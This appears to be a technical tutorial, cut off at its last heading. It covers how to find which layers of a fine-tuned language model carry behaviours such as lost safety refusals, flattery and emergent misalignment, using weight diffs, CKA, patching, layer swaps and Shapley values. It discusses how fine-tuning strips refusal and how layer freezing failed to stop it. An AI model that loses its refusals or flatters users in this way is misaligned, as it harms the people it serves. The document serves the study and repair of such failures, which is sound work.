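# Finding the layers that carry a fine-tuned behaviour, and whether that shows where to intervene

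## What it means to localise a behaviour in a fine-tuned model

Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained language model on a smaller and more specific set of examples. It can change the model's behaviour in ways the examples don't suggest. The model may stop refusing harmful requests, start refusing harmless ones, flatter its users or give dangerous advice. Researchers often try to localise such changes, which means finding which of the model's layers carry the new behaviour. They hope to use this knowledge to repair those layers, or to protect them the next time the model is trained.

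Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe a typical case in *When Safety Routing Breaks*. They fine-tuned all the weights of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight chat model from Meta, on 100 examples from Alpaca, a public collection of ordinary instructions and answers. The model's rate of unsafe answers to harmful requests in a standard benchmark rose from 6.2% to 75.4%.

An engineer who has both versions of the model and wants the refusals back without losing the fine-tune needs to know which layers to restore and which to protect next time. Published experiments on Llama models of this size support three different choices. Guo and colleagues point to the last of the 32 layers. In *Localizing Safety Alignment*, Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026) copied weights from a safety-trained Llama into a related model without that training, and found that layers 8 to 11 transferred more refusal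 than any other block of four. In *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) destroyed refusal by training on harmful examples, then recovered much of it by replacing the damaged model's internal state at around layer 17 with the original's. The results differ partly because the three groups used different fine-tunes, but the groups also measured different things.

### Layers, the residual stream and the update

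A language model of this kind is a stack of decoder layers. It splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one long vector of numbers for each token position. Every decoder layer has an attention part, which moves information between positions, and an MLP part, a small neural network that works on each position separately. Neither part replaces the vector. Each computes an output and adds it on, so the vector is a running sum, known as the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on model internals, write the step at layer $\ell$ as

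$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell),$$

where $h'_\ell$ is the stream after the attention part has added its output. With $a_k$ and $m_k$ for the attention and MLP outputs of layer $k$, the whole history up to layer $\ell$ is

$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} (a_k + m_k).$$

Here $h_0$ is the vector for the token before any layer has run. After the last layer, the model turns the final sum into a score for every possible next token.

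The formula leaves out a rescaling step that comes before each part. Barez and colleagues argue that for a fixed input this step is close to a linear map with one scaling factor, so the additive formula is still a good approximation. The approximation is slightly less reliable when an experimenter changes the stream, because the scaling factor changes too.

A later layer has access only to the sum of the earlier outputs. As *Multi-Head Attention Residuals* (2026) points out, layer 30 cannot pick out what layer 3 contributed unless that information has survived every addition in between. Some newer designs drop the fixed sum and let each layer weight the earlier outputs separately, and the reasoning below would need reworking for those models. Llama and Qwen, the models used in most of the experiments here, keep the fixed sum.

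Fine-tuning changes the values in the weight matrices but does not change this architecture. The update is the difference between the fine-tuned and original weights, $\Delta W = W_{\text{fine-tuned}} - W_{\text{original}}$. Anyone with both checkpoints can compute it for each matrix without seeing the training data. Lee and colleagues assume that their defender has both checkpoints but not the training data.

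Many fine-tunes use LoRA, a method that freezes the original weights and stores the update separately as a product of two thin matrices, $\Delta W = BA$ up to a constant. If $W$ is 4,096 by 4,096 and the rank (the shared inner dimension of $B$ and $A$) is 16, the update has about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. It is not confined to a few layers, though, since practitioners commonly attach LoRA matrices throughout the model. The low-rank restriction can matter a great deal for behaviour. When Guo and colleagues trained on the same 100 Alpaca examples, the unsafe rate was 2.4% with LoRA and 75.4% without it, though LoRA training on 5,000 examples raised the rate to 44.8%. They also used a different learning rate for LoRA, so the gap does not isolate the effect of low rank.

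### Layer numbers and relative depth

Models have different numbers of layers, so researchers compare layers across models by relative depth, the fraction of a model's layers up to and including the one in question. With layers numbered from 0, layer $\ell$ of a model with $L$ layers has a relative depth of $(\ell+1)/L$.

Lee and colleagues found that the original model's state restores refusal at layer 17 in Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, and at layer 20 in OLMo-2-13B, which has 40. These depths are 56% and 53% of the way through the models, which is nearly the same place. In Qwen2.5-14B and Yi-1.5-9B, which both have 48 layers, the depths are 67% and 83%. Converting layer numbers to fractions therefore removes most of the apparent difference between the first two models, but the difference between the other two is real. Nothing in training forces two models to do the same work at the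 same relative depth.

In Zong and colleagues' experiment, layers 8 to 11 ranked first in both model pairs, one with 28 layers and one with 32. Those layers sit 29% to 43% of the way up the smaller stack and 25% to 38% of the way up the larger. Because these ranges overlap and the experiment moved layers in blocks of four, it cannot show whether the two models agree in absolute or relative position. Inconsistent numbering can also cause errors. Some researchers number the layers from 0, while others use 0 for the input vector and start the layers at 1, so "layer 17" can refer to either of two neighbouring layers.

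### Four questions about where a behaviour is

"Which layers carry the behaviour?" can mean any of the following:

1. Which layers changed most during fine-tuning?
2. Which layers' updates produce the behaviour?
3. At which depth can the behaviour be read from the residual stream, or restored by changing it?
4. At which layer does an intervention work best?

The amount of change is usually the easiest of these to measure, but the least directly tied to behaviour. In *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change*, Ciaperoni, Pappalardo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a small Qwen model on bad medical advice and compared its internal states with the original's, layer by layer. The states diverged most at the third layer from the top. Because that could have been a side effect of training on any medical text, they tested whether the layer affected the model's advice by copying the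 original model's state into the fine-tuned model there. It did, and the share of urgent cases in which the fine-tuned model told the user to seek immediate help rose by 11.8 percentage points. The same operation at an early layer made no significant difference.

*Weight Patching* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between producing a behaviour and displaying it. A component in the middle of the network may look decisive because it collects and amplifies a signal that changed weights in earlier layers created. Copying its activations into the original model reproduces the behaviour, but copying only its weights may have little effect. For instruction-following, Sun and colleagues found shallow components whose changed weights supplied the signal, attention heads in the middle layers that gathered and routed it, and later components that turned it into text. An engineer could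 therefore find evidence for locating instruction-following at any of these three depths.

A signal read from the stream may reflect something other than the behaviour being studied. Lee and colleagues trained a simple linear classifier to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones using the model's internal state. In aligned models it scored between 0.946 and 0.976, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In the base models they were built from, which had no safety training, it scored between 0.907 and 0.944. Models that were never trained to refuse therefore already contain information about whether a request is harmful, so finding that information at some layer is only weak evidence about refusal.

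In *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026), patching single attention heads, the units that make up a layer's attention part, reversed at most 3 of 49 wrongful refusals. Steering at layer 30, which shifts the residual stream while the model runs, cut wrongful refusals from 55% to 17.55%. Both results implicate late layers, but only steering is useful as an intervention. In other studies, localisation did little to show where to intervene. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) found in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* that causal tracing barely predicts which layer is best to edit. Causal tracing looks for a stored fact by restoring clean activations in a run with a scrambled subject. Lee and colleagues froze every layer up to the depth where refusal could be restored, but repeating the attack with 100 harmful examples still removed refusal.

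### Why the answers differ

The running sum explains much of this. Suppose that refusal depends on how far the final vector points along some direction $r$, and that the model refuses when the score $r \cdot h_L$ is positive. That is a simplification, but a useful one. The score is then itself a sum of contributions:

$$r \cdot h_L = r \cdot h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{L} r \cdot (a_k + m_k).$$

Suppose the lower half of the network contributes +6 towards refusal and the upper half, after fine-tuning, contributes −8. The model complies, but the residual stream still carries a strong refusal signal at the halfway point, because the later layers override that signal without erasing it. Guo and colleagues saw roughly this pattern when they decoded the stream at each layer into scores for refusal words and compliance words. In the fine-tuned model, the refusal scores still rose through the middle and late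 layers, but the compliance scores rose earlier and ended higher.

To repair the model, the engineer needs to raise the total from −2 to above zero, and the increase can come from any layer. She can undo the change in the upper layers or add +3 at a layer that fine-tuning never touched. Hase and colleagues offer a similar explanation for their result on facts. They suggest that information builds up over many layers, so an edit at one layer can override what earlier or later layers have contributed. In practice, an early addition also alters what every later layer computes, so its final effect may be larger or smaller than the amount added. An intervention need not target a layer or change any weights. Guo and colleagues took a version of the model with extra safety training, whose unsafe rate had risen to 59.6% after fine-tuning, and reduced the rate to 2.1% by making its replies begin with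 an apology.

### Necessity and sufficiency

A claim about where a behaviour is located is testable if it specifies what would happen when a component is removed or supplied alone. Barez and colleagues call a component necessary for a behaviour if removing it makes the behaviour disappear, and sufficient if the behaviour occurs when only that component is active. The same definitions apply to updates. Let $\theta_0$ be the original weights, $\Delta$ the whole update and $\Delta_S$ the part of the update in layer group $S$. The group's update is sufficient if the model $\theta_0 + \Delta_S$ shows the new behaviour, and necessary if the model $\theta_0 + \Delta - \Delta_S$ does not show it. In practice both are matters of degree, so it is better to report how much of the behaviour each model shows than to give a yes or no.

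Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) stress in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that necessity and sufficiency don't imply each other. If an early layer's update creates a signal and a later layer's update responds to it, both updates are necessary but neither is sufficient. If two layers can each produce the behaviour unaided, either is sufficient, so neither is necessary. Experiments that only remove updates will miss the second case, and experiments that only add them will miss the first. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) restates the point and proposes running both kinds of test together.

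Localisation is harder when several layers write in the same direction. Suppose the original model has a refusal score of +5, and fine-tuning changes five layers, each lowering the score by 2. The total is −5, so the model complies. Removing any one of the five updates gives −3, so the fine-tuned model still complies. Adding any one of them to the original model gives +3, so it still refuses. Testing one layer at a time would therefore find nothing, whether by removing updates or adding them, even though these five layers are wholly responsible for the change. Any three of the updates would be sufficient to make the original model comply, so a researcher who happened to test three could mistake those layers for the only ones responsible.

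Networks can also compensate for damage. Heimersheim and Nanda describe backup components that become active when an experimenter disables the usual ones. In one case they cite, the backups made up for about 70% of the lost effect, so a removal test would show only about 30% of what the disabled components normally contribute.

A layer's update changes only that layer's weights, whereas the residual stream at that layer also contains everything the layers below have added. Guo and colleagues copied the stream at the last layer from the aligned model into the fine-tuned one, which restored 96.9% of the difference between refusal and compliance scores. They concluded that the final layer's computation is the dominant cause. But only a rescaling and the conversion into token scores follow the last layer, so that copy would restore nearly everything wherever the damage had occurred. Lee and colleagues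 use the equivalent operation only to set the top of their scale. The smaller restoration from copies at lower layers is more informative. Guo and colleagues also found that, in one of the last layer's MLP matrices, the sensitivity of refusal to small weight changes rose 11.2-fold after fine-tuning, against 1.2-fold for a science question-answering task. They may therefore be right about the last layer, but the 96.9% figure adds little support for that conclusion.

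### Making a behaviour measurable

All of these tests compare how much of a behaviour two models show, so their results depend on how the behaviour is measured. Ciaperoni and colleagues define a behaviour by a metric, and a behavioural shift as a change in that metric larger than a set threshold. In their medical example, the metric is the share of 93 urgent prompts on which the model recommends immediate care, and the threshold is ten percentage points. They also trained a placebo model on correct medical advice with the same LoRA settings, which let them distinguish the effect of bad advice from the effect of medical fine-tuning in general. Training on bad advice lowered the rate by more than the threshold, while the placebo's change was not statistically significant.

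The choice of scorer can change the answer. Lee and colleagues scored 91,090 responses to harmful prompts with both a pattern match for explicit refusals and Llama-Guard, a model that classifies text as safe or unsafe. The two disagreed on 9,653 responses, more than one in ten. In 92% of these cases, the response contained no explicit refusal but Llama-Guard rated it safe. An evasive answer or a lecture on the law can be harmless without being a refusal, so subtracting the unsafe rate from 100% does not give the refusal rate.

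A broken model can also look safe, because gibberish contains no harmful instructions. To check coherence, Lee and colleagues count a refusal only if the original model assigns the text a reasonably high probability. They also test whether the model still answers harmless questions. This second test matters because an intervention can increase refusals of harmless prompts too. In one model pair studied by Zong and colleagues, copying all the MLP weights from the safety-trained model produced refusals on 19 of 30 harmful prompts and 11 of 30 harmless ones. Zong and colleagues had selected prompts on which the two source models disagreed, so these figures measure how much of the difference the weights carried over, not how often the model would refuse in ordinary use.

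Finally, fine-tuning can reduce a model's general ability. In the opening case, the model's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, fell from 68.6% to 55.0%. Guo and colleagues describe this loss of utility as mild next to the collapse of refusal. That comparison is fair, but a drop of more than 13 points is still large. After training on 5,000 examples, the score was 28.0%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. The unsafe rate was about the same as before, at 71.2%, but the model had lost far more than its refusals. A search for "the refusal layers" in that model could easily find layers that matter for everything it does.

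Emergent misalignment is broadly harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples, as when a model trained on bad medical advice also begins to give malicious answers about unrelated subjects. Localising it requires test prompts from outside the training domain, because the breadth of the behaviour is what needs explaining. Ciaperoni and colleagues borrow their fine-tuning set-up from research on emergent misalignment, but they score answers to medical questions. Their result is therefore evidence about which layer carries bad medical advice, and a separate experiment is needed to test whether the same layer carries the wider misbehaviour.

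## Measuring how much each layer changed

An engineer with checkpoints from before and after fine-tuning can find the layers that changed most before testing the model's behaviour. She can subtract one set of weights from the other, or run the same text through both models and compare their activations. Both methods take little compute, and researchers often use them to decide which layers to test further. Several experiments from 2026 show that how much a layer changed can be a poor guide to its effect on behaviour.

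### Comparing the weights

The usual measure is relative weight change, the size of a layer's update divided by the size of its original weights:

$$D_\ell = \frac{\|\Delta W_\ell\|_F}{\|W_\ell\|_F}.$$

The Frobenius norm $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries, taken here over every matrix in the layer. If a layer's weights have norm 200 and its update has norm 1, the layer has changed by 0.5%. The calculation requires only the two checkpoints. With LoRA, the engineer should multiply the two thin matrices, $B$ and $A$, before taking the norm, because doubling $B$ and halving $A$ leaves the update unchanged but changes the norm of each factor.

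The norm does not show what the update does. The update changes a matrix's output on an input $x$ by $\Delta W x$, so a large update has no effect on inputs that it maps to zero, and a small one can have a large effect if it acts on a direction that most inputs share. The norm also does not separate the different things a model learned. A model trained on bad medical advice learns medical vocabulary as well as bad advice, and both contribute to $\Delta W$.

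### Comparing the activations

The simplest activation measure is the cosine similarity between the two models' residual streams at the same token and layer:

$$\cos_\ell(x) = \frac{h_\ell^{\text{orig}}(x)\cdot h_\ell^{\text{ft}}(x)}{\|h_\ell^{\text{orig}}(x)\|\,\|h_\ell^{\text{ft}}(x)\|}.$$

A value of 1 means that the two vectors point the same way, whatever their lengths. The comparison makes sense because the fine-tuned model started from the original's weights, so the two models share coordinates. It would mean little for two models trained separately.

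Linear CKA (centred kernel alignment) compares the relations between inputs instead. The experimenter runs $N$ inputs through one model and stacks the activations at a layer into a matrix $H$ with $N$ rows. The product $HH^\top$ is then a table of how similar each input is to every other. After centring this table to get $K$, and doing the same for the second model to get $K'$, she computes

$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\mathrm{tr}(KK')}{\sqrt{\mathrm{tr}(KK)\,\mathrm{tr}(K'K')}}.$$

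The result is 1 when the two tables are identical except for scale. Rotating all the activations leaves the table unchanged, so CKA can compare layers of different widths, but it misses some real changes. If fine-tuning rotated the stream at layer 10 and left the later layers as they were, CKA at layer 10 would still be 1, even though the later layers would read from the wrong directions.

Both measures need a set of inputs and can give different answers on different inputs. They also pick up changes made in lower layers, because the stream is a running sum. *Not How Many, But Which* (2026) gives an example from models trained on mathematics with a selected subset of LoRA parameters. Most of those parameters were in the lower layers, but when the researchers decoded the stream into token scores at each depth, the predictions had changed most in the later layers. An engineer who chose layers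 by how much their activations changed would have picked ones with few of the trained parameters.

A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, that predicts a labelled property from the activations at one layer. Comparing probe accuracy in the original and fine-tuned models shows where fine-tuning made the property easier or harder to read. This requires both models and labelled examples, and the accuracy depends on the choice of examples and the size of the probe. Steering at a layer may leave the behaviour unchanged even if a probe succeeds there. Ciaperoni and colleagues trained a probe to distinguish the original model's medical answers from the fine-tuned model's, and it scored above 0.9 at the layer they had chosen. This confirms that the two models differ at that layer, but gives no reason to prefer it to neighbouring layers.

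### Most change appears near the output

In *Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning*, Billa (2026) carried out 240 fine-tuning runs on 15 models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. Thirteen were transformers and two, Mamba and RWKV, were recurrent. For each run, Billa recorded activations on 290 fixed inputs before and after training, at seven depths from 10% to 100% of the way up the model. Billa then measured the change at each depth as one minus CKA and as Procrustes distance, which is the gap that remains after rotating one set of activations to fit the other as closely as possible. The slope of a straight line fitted to the seven values is positive when change grows towards the output.

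The slope was positive in 189 of the 190 runs that used ordinary training set-ups, and −0.03 in the other. Two of the five set-ups favour a positive slope by design, since one gave lower layers smaller learning rates and the other froze the bottom half of the model. But the pattern also held with a single learning rate for all layers, and with LoRA throughout.

How concentrated the change was depended mostly on the architecture. The last of the seven depths accounted for 98% of the total change in GPT-2, 47% in Pythia and 41% in BERT-base. In eight of the nine models Billa tested, the slope also tended to be steeper when the new training objective was less like the original one. He measured this similarity from the gradients before fine-tuning.

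### What happens when every layer takes equal steps

There is a dull explanation for this pattern. Later layers are closer to the loss and may simply receive larger updates. Billa tested this by rescaling every layer's update after each training step:

$$W_\ell \leftarrow W_\ell^{\text{old}} + \tau\,\frac{\|W_\ell^{\text{old}}\|}{\|\Delta W_\ell\|}\,\Delta W_\ell, \qquad \tau = 0.001.$$

Here $\Delta W_\ell$ is the optimiser's update from that one step. The control keeps the direction of each layer's update but rescales its length to exactly 0.1% of the layer's norm. For a layer with norm 100, it lengthens an update of 0.02 to 0.1 and shortens an update of 0.5 to 0.1.

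Billa applied this control to five small transformers. Three have sequential blocks, as in Llama and Qwen, where the MLP reads the stream after attention has added its output. In the other two, Pythia and CodeGen, attention and the MLP read the same stream in parallel. The table gives the slope under standard training, then under equal steps. Billa classes SimCSE and Barlow Twins, which train the model's representations of whole sentences, as contrastive objectives.

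| Model | Blocks | Word prediction | Filling in spans | SimCSE | Barlow Twins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | Sequential | 0.265 → 0.238 | 0.234 → 0.239 | 0.546 → 0.668 | 0.639 → 0.666 |
| OPT-125m | Sequential | 0.208 → 0.296 | 0.187 → 0.385 | 0.332 → −0.233 | 0.304 → 0.348 |
| GPT-2 medium | Sequential | 0.513 → 0.605 | 0.438 → 0.595 | 0.849 → −0.006 | 0.648 → 0.384 |
| Pythia-160m | Parallel | 0.131 → 0.000 | 0.179 → 0.018 | 0.418 → −0.106 | 0.283 → −0.236 |
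| CodeGen-350M | Parallel | 0.272 → 0.160 | 0.314 → 0.162 | 0.397 → −0.146 | 0.278 → −0.159 |

The slope persisted in 10 of the 12 sequential cases and became steeper in some. In the parallel models, it clearly persisted only in CodeGen, on the two word-based objectives. Pythia's 0.018 is so close to zero that Billa counts it as collapsed in one tally and persisting in another. The difference between the two designs did not hold in larger models. On next-word prediction with equal steps, the slope was 0.099 in OPT-1.3B and 0.265 in Pythia-1.4B, so the parallel model had the steeper slope.

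Billa takes a surviving slope as a sign of depth structure in the model itself, and a collapse as a sign that the original slope came from unequal updates. Either result could have another cause. Changes accumulate up the residual stream, so equal updates in every layer could produce an upward slope even if the upper layers had no special role. As Billa notes, a collapse could also come from noise, because the contrastive objectives send almost no gradient to the early layers of next-word models, and the control scales those tiny updates up to full size. The control also fixes the length of each step but not the total distance moved, so a layer whose steps all point the same way will end up further from its starting weights than one whose steps cancel out.

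Even so, the experiment shows that the same GPT-2 can have a steep or flat depth profile, depending on the objective and on how the optimiser scales its steps. Billa concludes that any statement about the profile should name the architecture, objective, optimiser and scale. A peak near the output is weak evidence that those layers are behind a model's loss of refusal behaviour, because nearly every fine-tune produces one. It would be more useful to compare the profile with one from a harmless fine-tune of the same model with the same settings. Billa's runs can't provide that baseline for refusal, because they all trained on Wikipedia text and included no instruction tuning or reinforcement learning from human feedback.

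He also tried using the profile to choose which layers to train. With the number of trainable parameters held equal, LoRA matrices in the layers that had changed most did better than randomly placed ones in five of six comparisons on Mamba. On BERT-base, they did better on one objective and worse on two. Spreading the matrices over all layers usually did better than either approach.

### Large updates with little effect

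The norm of a layer's weight update varies with depth. Abbes, Islah and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Layer-Importance Reveal About Transformers and State-Space Models?*, compared the norm of each layer's LoRA update with the rise in loss when they bypassed that layer in the original model. The two rankings were negatively correlated in every transformer they tested up to 14 billion parameters. The largest updates were in late layers, while the original model depended most on early ones. The correlation stayed negative when they used full fine-tuning and when they divided by the weight norm, but it was close to zero in the two largest models, Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B.

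Bypassing a layer removes everything the layer does, including what it did before fine-tuning, so this result doesn't show that large updates are unimportant. To test whether the update matters, an experimenter has to remove the update and keep the layer.

In *FRAMES2LORA*, Suri, Baskar and Manocha (2026) used a separate network to turn a video into a LoRA update for a small vision-language model, which lets the model describe the video without having it in the input. They deleted the update one layer at a time and measured the change in the probability of a reference caption. Some early layers had large updates whose removal made little difference, while removing the updates of several later layers lowered the probability more. Because a network generated the updates in a single pass, rather than through ordinary training, the result may not apply to other fine-tunes. Deleting one layer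 at a time can also miss layers that compensate for each other's removal.

Within an adapter, the norm was more informative. Suri and colleagues split each update into 16 directions and ranked them by norm. Keeping only the largest direction gave a word-overlap score of 0.089, compared with 0.056 for keeping only the smallest and 0.126 for the full adapter. Keeping the largest eight matched the full adapter. But deleting only the largest gave 0.132, slightly better than the full adapter, although the confidence intervals overlap.

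Other results are just as mixed. *Sensitivity, Causality, and Repair Dissociate* (2026) reports correlations between a per-layer update ratio and the effectiveness of LoRA of −0.517 in one model and +0.394 and +0.430 in two others. Picking the layers with the highest ratio would therefore tend to help in two of these models and hurt in the third. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) uses a training task built around a signal at a known layer, and finds that the MLP updates generally peaked at that layer and the attention updates one layer later. This suggests that weight change can identify the right layer, at least when the task depends on one layer.

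### A CKA peak that repeats

Using linear CKA, Ciaperoni and colleagues found that fine-tuning changed the third layer from the top of their 24-layer Qwen model the most. When they paraphrased the prompts, the new layer-by-layer profile correlated with the original at 0.99, and they found the same correlation across three fine-tunes with different random seeds. Their summary of the experiment labels this evidence "correlational".

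The label is right. Repeating a measurement rules out an accident of wording or of one training run, but not a side effect that occurs every time, so the case for this layer still depends on the patching result described earlier.

The method was harder to apply to larger models. In Qwen3-4B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B, linear CKA was lowest at the last layer, where patching trivially reproduces the original model's output. Ciaperoni and colleagues traced this to a few hidden dimensions with very large values, and recomputed CKA after putting all dimensions on the same scale. The lowest point moved to layer 13 of 32 in Llama. In Qwen3-4B it moved to layer 15 of 36, but patching there produced some broken text, so they used layer 13. In Qwen2.5-14B it stayed at the last layer, so they used the third from the top to match the small model. Patching moved the answers towards the original model's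 in all three, but only in Llama was the patched layer the one with the lowest rescaled CKA.

### Displacement, weight change and grafting

The most direct test of a measure of layer change is to use it to choose layers and see whether the choice works. Lee, Yu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Transferring an analysis of human brain organization to language models*, using six sets of models from the Ministral, Qwen and Llama families, with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Each set had a base model, an instruction-tuned version and a version trained for reasoning.

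Their measure starts from 11 points inside each layer, such as the input to the attention part and the output of the MLP part. For one model, they computed CKA between every pair of points in the whole network. A technique from brain imaging then reduced this table to a single axis, called the principal gradient, on which points with similar representations sit close together. (It has nothing to do with the loss gradient used in training.) After lining up the axes of two models and averaging within each layer, they took the distance between the layer's two positions:

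$$|\Delta_\ell| = |g_\ell^{\text{reasoning}} - g_\ell^{\text{base}}|.$$

This displacement is large when a layer's relation to the rest of the network has changed. Ranking layers by displacement and by relative weight change gave almost unrelated orders. The median Spearman correlation between the two rankings was −0.014 across twelve comparisons, two for each set of models.

The researchers then chose one run of adjacent layers with high displacement in each reasoning model, covering 15% to 35% of the network. They grafted those layers into the instruction-tuned model by copying all their weights, without further training. Average accuracy rose by 3.2 percentage points on MATH-87, a set of competition problems, and by 4.2 and 5.1 points on the harder AIME exams of 2024 and 2025. Grafts of the same width that did not overlap the chosen layers lowered accuracy on average. With the chosen grafts,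 the model still solved 91.9% of the problems it could solve before, against 82.2% with the non-overlapping ones.

Displacement therefore predicted better-than-average positions for a graft. The graft chosen by displacement beat the mean of the other positions in all 18 combinations of model and test, though the 95% interval for the difference includes zero in ten of them. In all 18, it also beat grafts of the same width centred on the peak of weight change and on the peak of a CKA-based measure. All three rules used the same pair of models, so this is the best evidence here that the choice of measure matters.

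The prediction depended on the inputs used to compute displacement. Layers chosen with MATH-87 problems beat the average of three random alternatives in five of six models, but layers chosen with AIME 2025 problems did so in only one of six, even when the test was AIME 2025 itself. Displacement also did not always pick the best layers. Grafting reasoning weights into a medical Llama improved mathematics most at layers 10 to 17, while displacement had picked layers 15 to 22. In the largest Ministral model, the chosen layers coincided with a window at the centre of the network, so always choosing the middle layers would have worked equally well there.

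Displacement can also stop growing while behaviour keeps changing. In OLMo 3 7B, whose training checkpoints are public, the displacement pattern in layers 8 to 14 was nearly complete after 12,000 steps of reasoning training, but accuracy on the AIME maths exams rose by another 13 to 18 points after that.

Lee, Yu and colleagues also used displacement to choose layers 13 to 18 of the medical model, then swapped those layers in both directions with its instruction-tuned parent. Moving the medical weights into the parent raised its score on medical exam questions from 63.2% to 69.6%, about two-thirds of the way to the medical model's 73.0%. Moving the parent's weights into the medical model raised its score slightly, to 73.8%, a change within the margin of error. The score should have fallen if the skill depended on those layers. In the terms of the previous section, the layers' weights were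 partly sufficient for the medical skill but not necessary for it. Measuring how much the layers changed could not have shown this without the swap.

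## Swapping and removing the weights of layer groups

The medical Llama experiment used a weight swap, the most direct test of what a layer group's update does. The experimenter combines some layers from one checkpoint with the remaining layers from another, then runs this hybrid on the same prompts as the two original models. The hybrid gets no further training, so it can differ from the original models only through the swapped weights.

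### Building the hybrids

Joining layers from two different networks normally requires a transformation layer, which converts the activations from one network's lower layers into a form that the other's upper layers can use. *KLAS* (2026) describes this general technique, called model stitching. Two checkpoints that share a starting point can usually be joined without a transformation layer, because fine-tuning changes the weights so little that the upper layers of one can still use the activations from the lower layers of the other.

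The procedure has six steps:

1. Score both checkpoints on the behaviour. If a swap can only move the score slightly, it can't rank the layers, as in *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), where swapping blocks of a 13-billion-parameter OLMo-2 changed its MMLU score by 0.003 or less.
2. Choose the layer groups before testing any hybrid. A 32-layer model divides into eight blocks of four. Full fine-tuning can also change the embeddings and the output matrix, which belong to no decoder layer, so these need a group of their own or must stay the same in every hybrid.
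3. Build the hybrids. In a cutpoint sweep, the layers below some layer $k$ come from one checkpoint and the rest from the other, and $k$ moves up the network. In a block swap, only one run of adjacent layers comes from the second checkpoint.
4. Run both directions. Copying a group's fine-tuned layers into the original model tests whether their update is sufficient, and copying the original layers into the fine-tuned model tests whether it is necessary. With LoRA, setting the group's update to zero has the same effect as copying the original layers back.
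5. Score each hybrid on the behaviour, on coherence, and on some task that the fine-tune should have left alone.
6. Repeat the swap with matched controls.

The simplest control transplants the same number of layers from elsewhere in the network. In their reasoning experiment, Lee, Yu and colleagues grafted a fixed number of layers in each model and moved the starting layer up two at a time, which gave 76 positions across the six models. Equal numbers of layers can contain updates of very different sizes, so a second control might match the norm of the update, or replace it with a random one of the same norm. The control layers also have to lie outside the group being tested. In *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026), which swaps attention patterns instead of weights, a programming error made six of the eight random layer sets in a first run overlap the target layers.

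### A worked example with three groups

In an invented example, fine-tuning makes a model flatter its users on 80% of test prompts, while the original model never does. The experimenter divides the layers into early (E), middle (M) and late (L) groups, then keeps the weight updates from fine-tuning in some groups and removes them from the others.

| Groups that keep their update | Rate of flattery |
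|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| E | 0.02 |
| M | 0.30 |
| L | 0.05 |
| E and M | 0.35 |
| E and L | 0.08 |
| M and L | 0.70 |
| All | 0.80 |

The late update produces almost nothing by itself, only 0.05. But removing it from the fine-tuned model lowers the rate from 0.80 to 0.35, a loss of 0.45. It is therefore necessary for more than half of the behaviour and far from sufficient for it. The reason is an interaction with the middle layers. Writing $v(S)$ for the rate when only the groups in $S$ keep their updates, the interaction between M and L is

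$$v(ML) - v(M) - v(L) + v(\varnothing) = 0.70 - 0.30 - 0.05 + 0 = 0.35.$$

Together, the two updates produce 0.35 more than the sum of their separate effects. Perhaps the middle layers create a signal that the late layers turn into flattering text, but other mechanisms could produce the same numbers.

A cutpoint sweep in only one direction would be misleading for this model. Adding the updates from the bottom up raises the rate from 0 to 0.02, 0.35 and then 0.80, with the largest jump at the late layers. Adding them from the top down raises it from 0 to 0.05, 0.70 and then 0.80, with the largest jump at the middle layers. Both sweeps are correct, but they measure each group's effect with different updates already in place.

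For this reason, *Same Targets, Different Computation* (2026) recommends testing any late-layer change twice, once with the fine-tuned model's earlier layers beneath it and once with the original model's. The two results can be similar. In OpenMath2, a model fine-tuned on mathematics, the late layers raised the target answer's score margin by more than three logits (the units of the raw token scores) even when the earlier layers came from a base model without the maths training.

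The Shapley value combines all of these comparisons into one number per group. *L-Shapley and C-Shapley* (2018) traces it to cooperative game theory, where it divides a payoff among players who worked together. The experimenter imagines adding the updates in every possible order and averages what a group contributes when its turn comes. Three groups have six orders. The late update comes first in two of them and adds 0.05. It adds 0.06 when only E precedes it, 0.40 when only M does, and 0.45 in the two orders where it comes last:

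$$\phi_L = \frac{0.05 + 0.05 + 0.06 + 0.40 + 0.45 + 0.45}{6} \approx 0.243.$$

The same calculation gives 0.503 for M and 0.053 for E. The three shares add up to 0.80, the whole effect of fine-tuning. For $n$ groups forming the set $N$, the general formula is

$$\phi_g = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{g\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{g\}) - v(S)\bigr].$$

Exact Shapley values quickly become impractical to compute as the number of layer groups grows. *Efficient Shapley Value-based Non-Uniform Pruning of Large Language Models* (2025) puts the number of evaluations for 32 separate layers at $32 \times 2^{32}$. Storing and reusing each score still leaves about 4.3 billion hybrids to test. Grouping the layers into eight blocks of four reduces that number to 256.

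Sampling can reduce the computation further, with some bias. *Investigating Layer Importance in Large Language Models* (2024) estimates Shapley values for whole layers by deleting at most four at a time, because a model that has lost many layers performs at chance. This limit makes the estimates too high, although the paper claims that it preserves the layers' ranking. Removing fine-tuning updates instead of whole layers makes the limit unnecessary, because removing every update just restores the original model. The experimenter can therefore sample complete orderings of the layers.

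A Shapley value fairly summarises how much a layer group contributes to the behaviour, but it is a poor guide to which group to restore. L's share of 0.243, for example, averages over contributions as different as 0.05 and 0.45. An engineer who can restore only one group to its original weights should compare how much restoring each one reduces the behaviour, which is 0.72 for M, 0.45 for L and 0.10 for E. The Shapley value averages these reductions with results from hybrids she doesn't plan to use.

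### Even weight changes with uneven effects in a coding model

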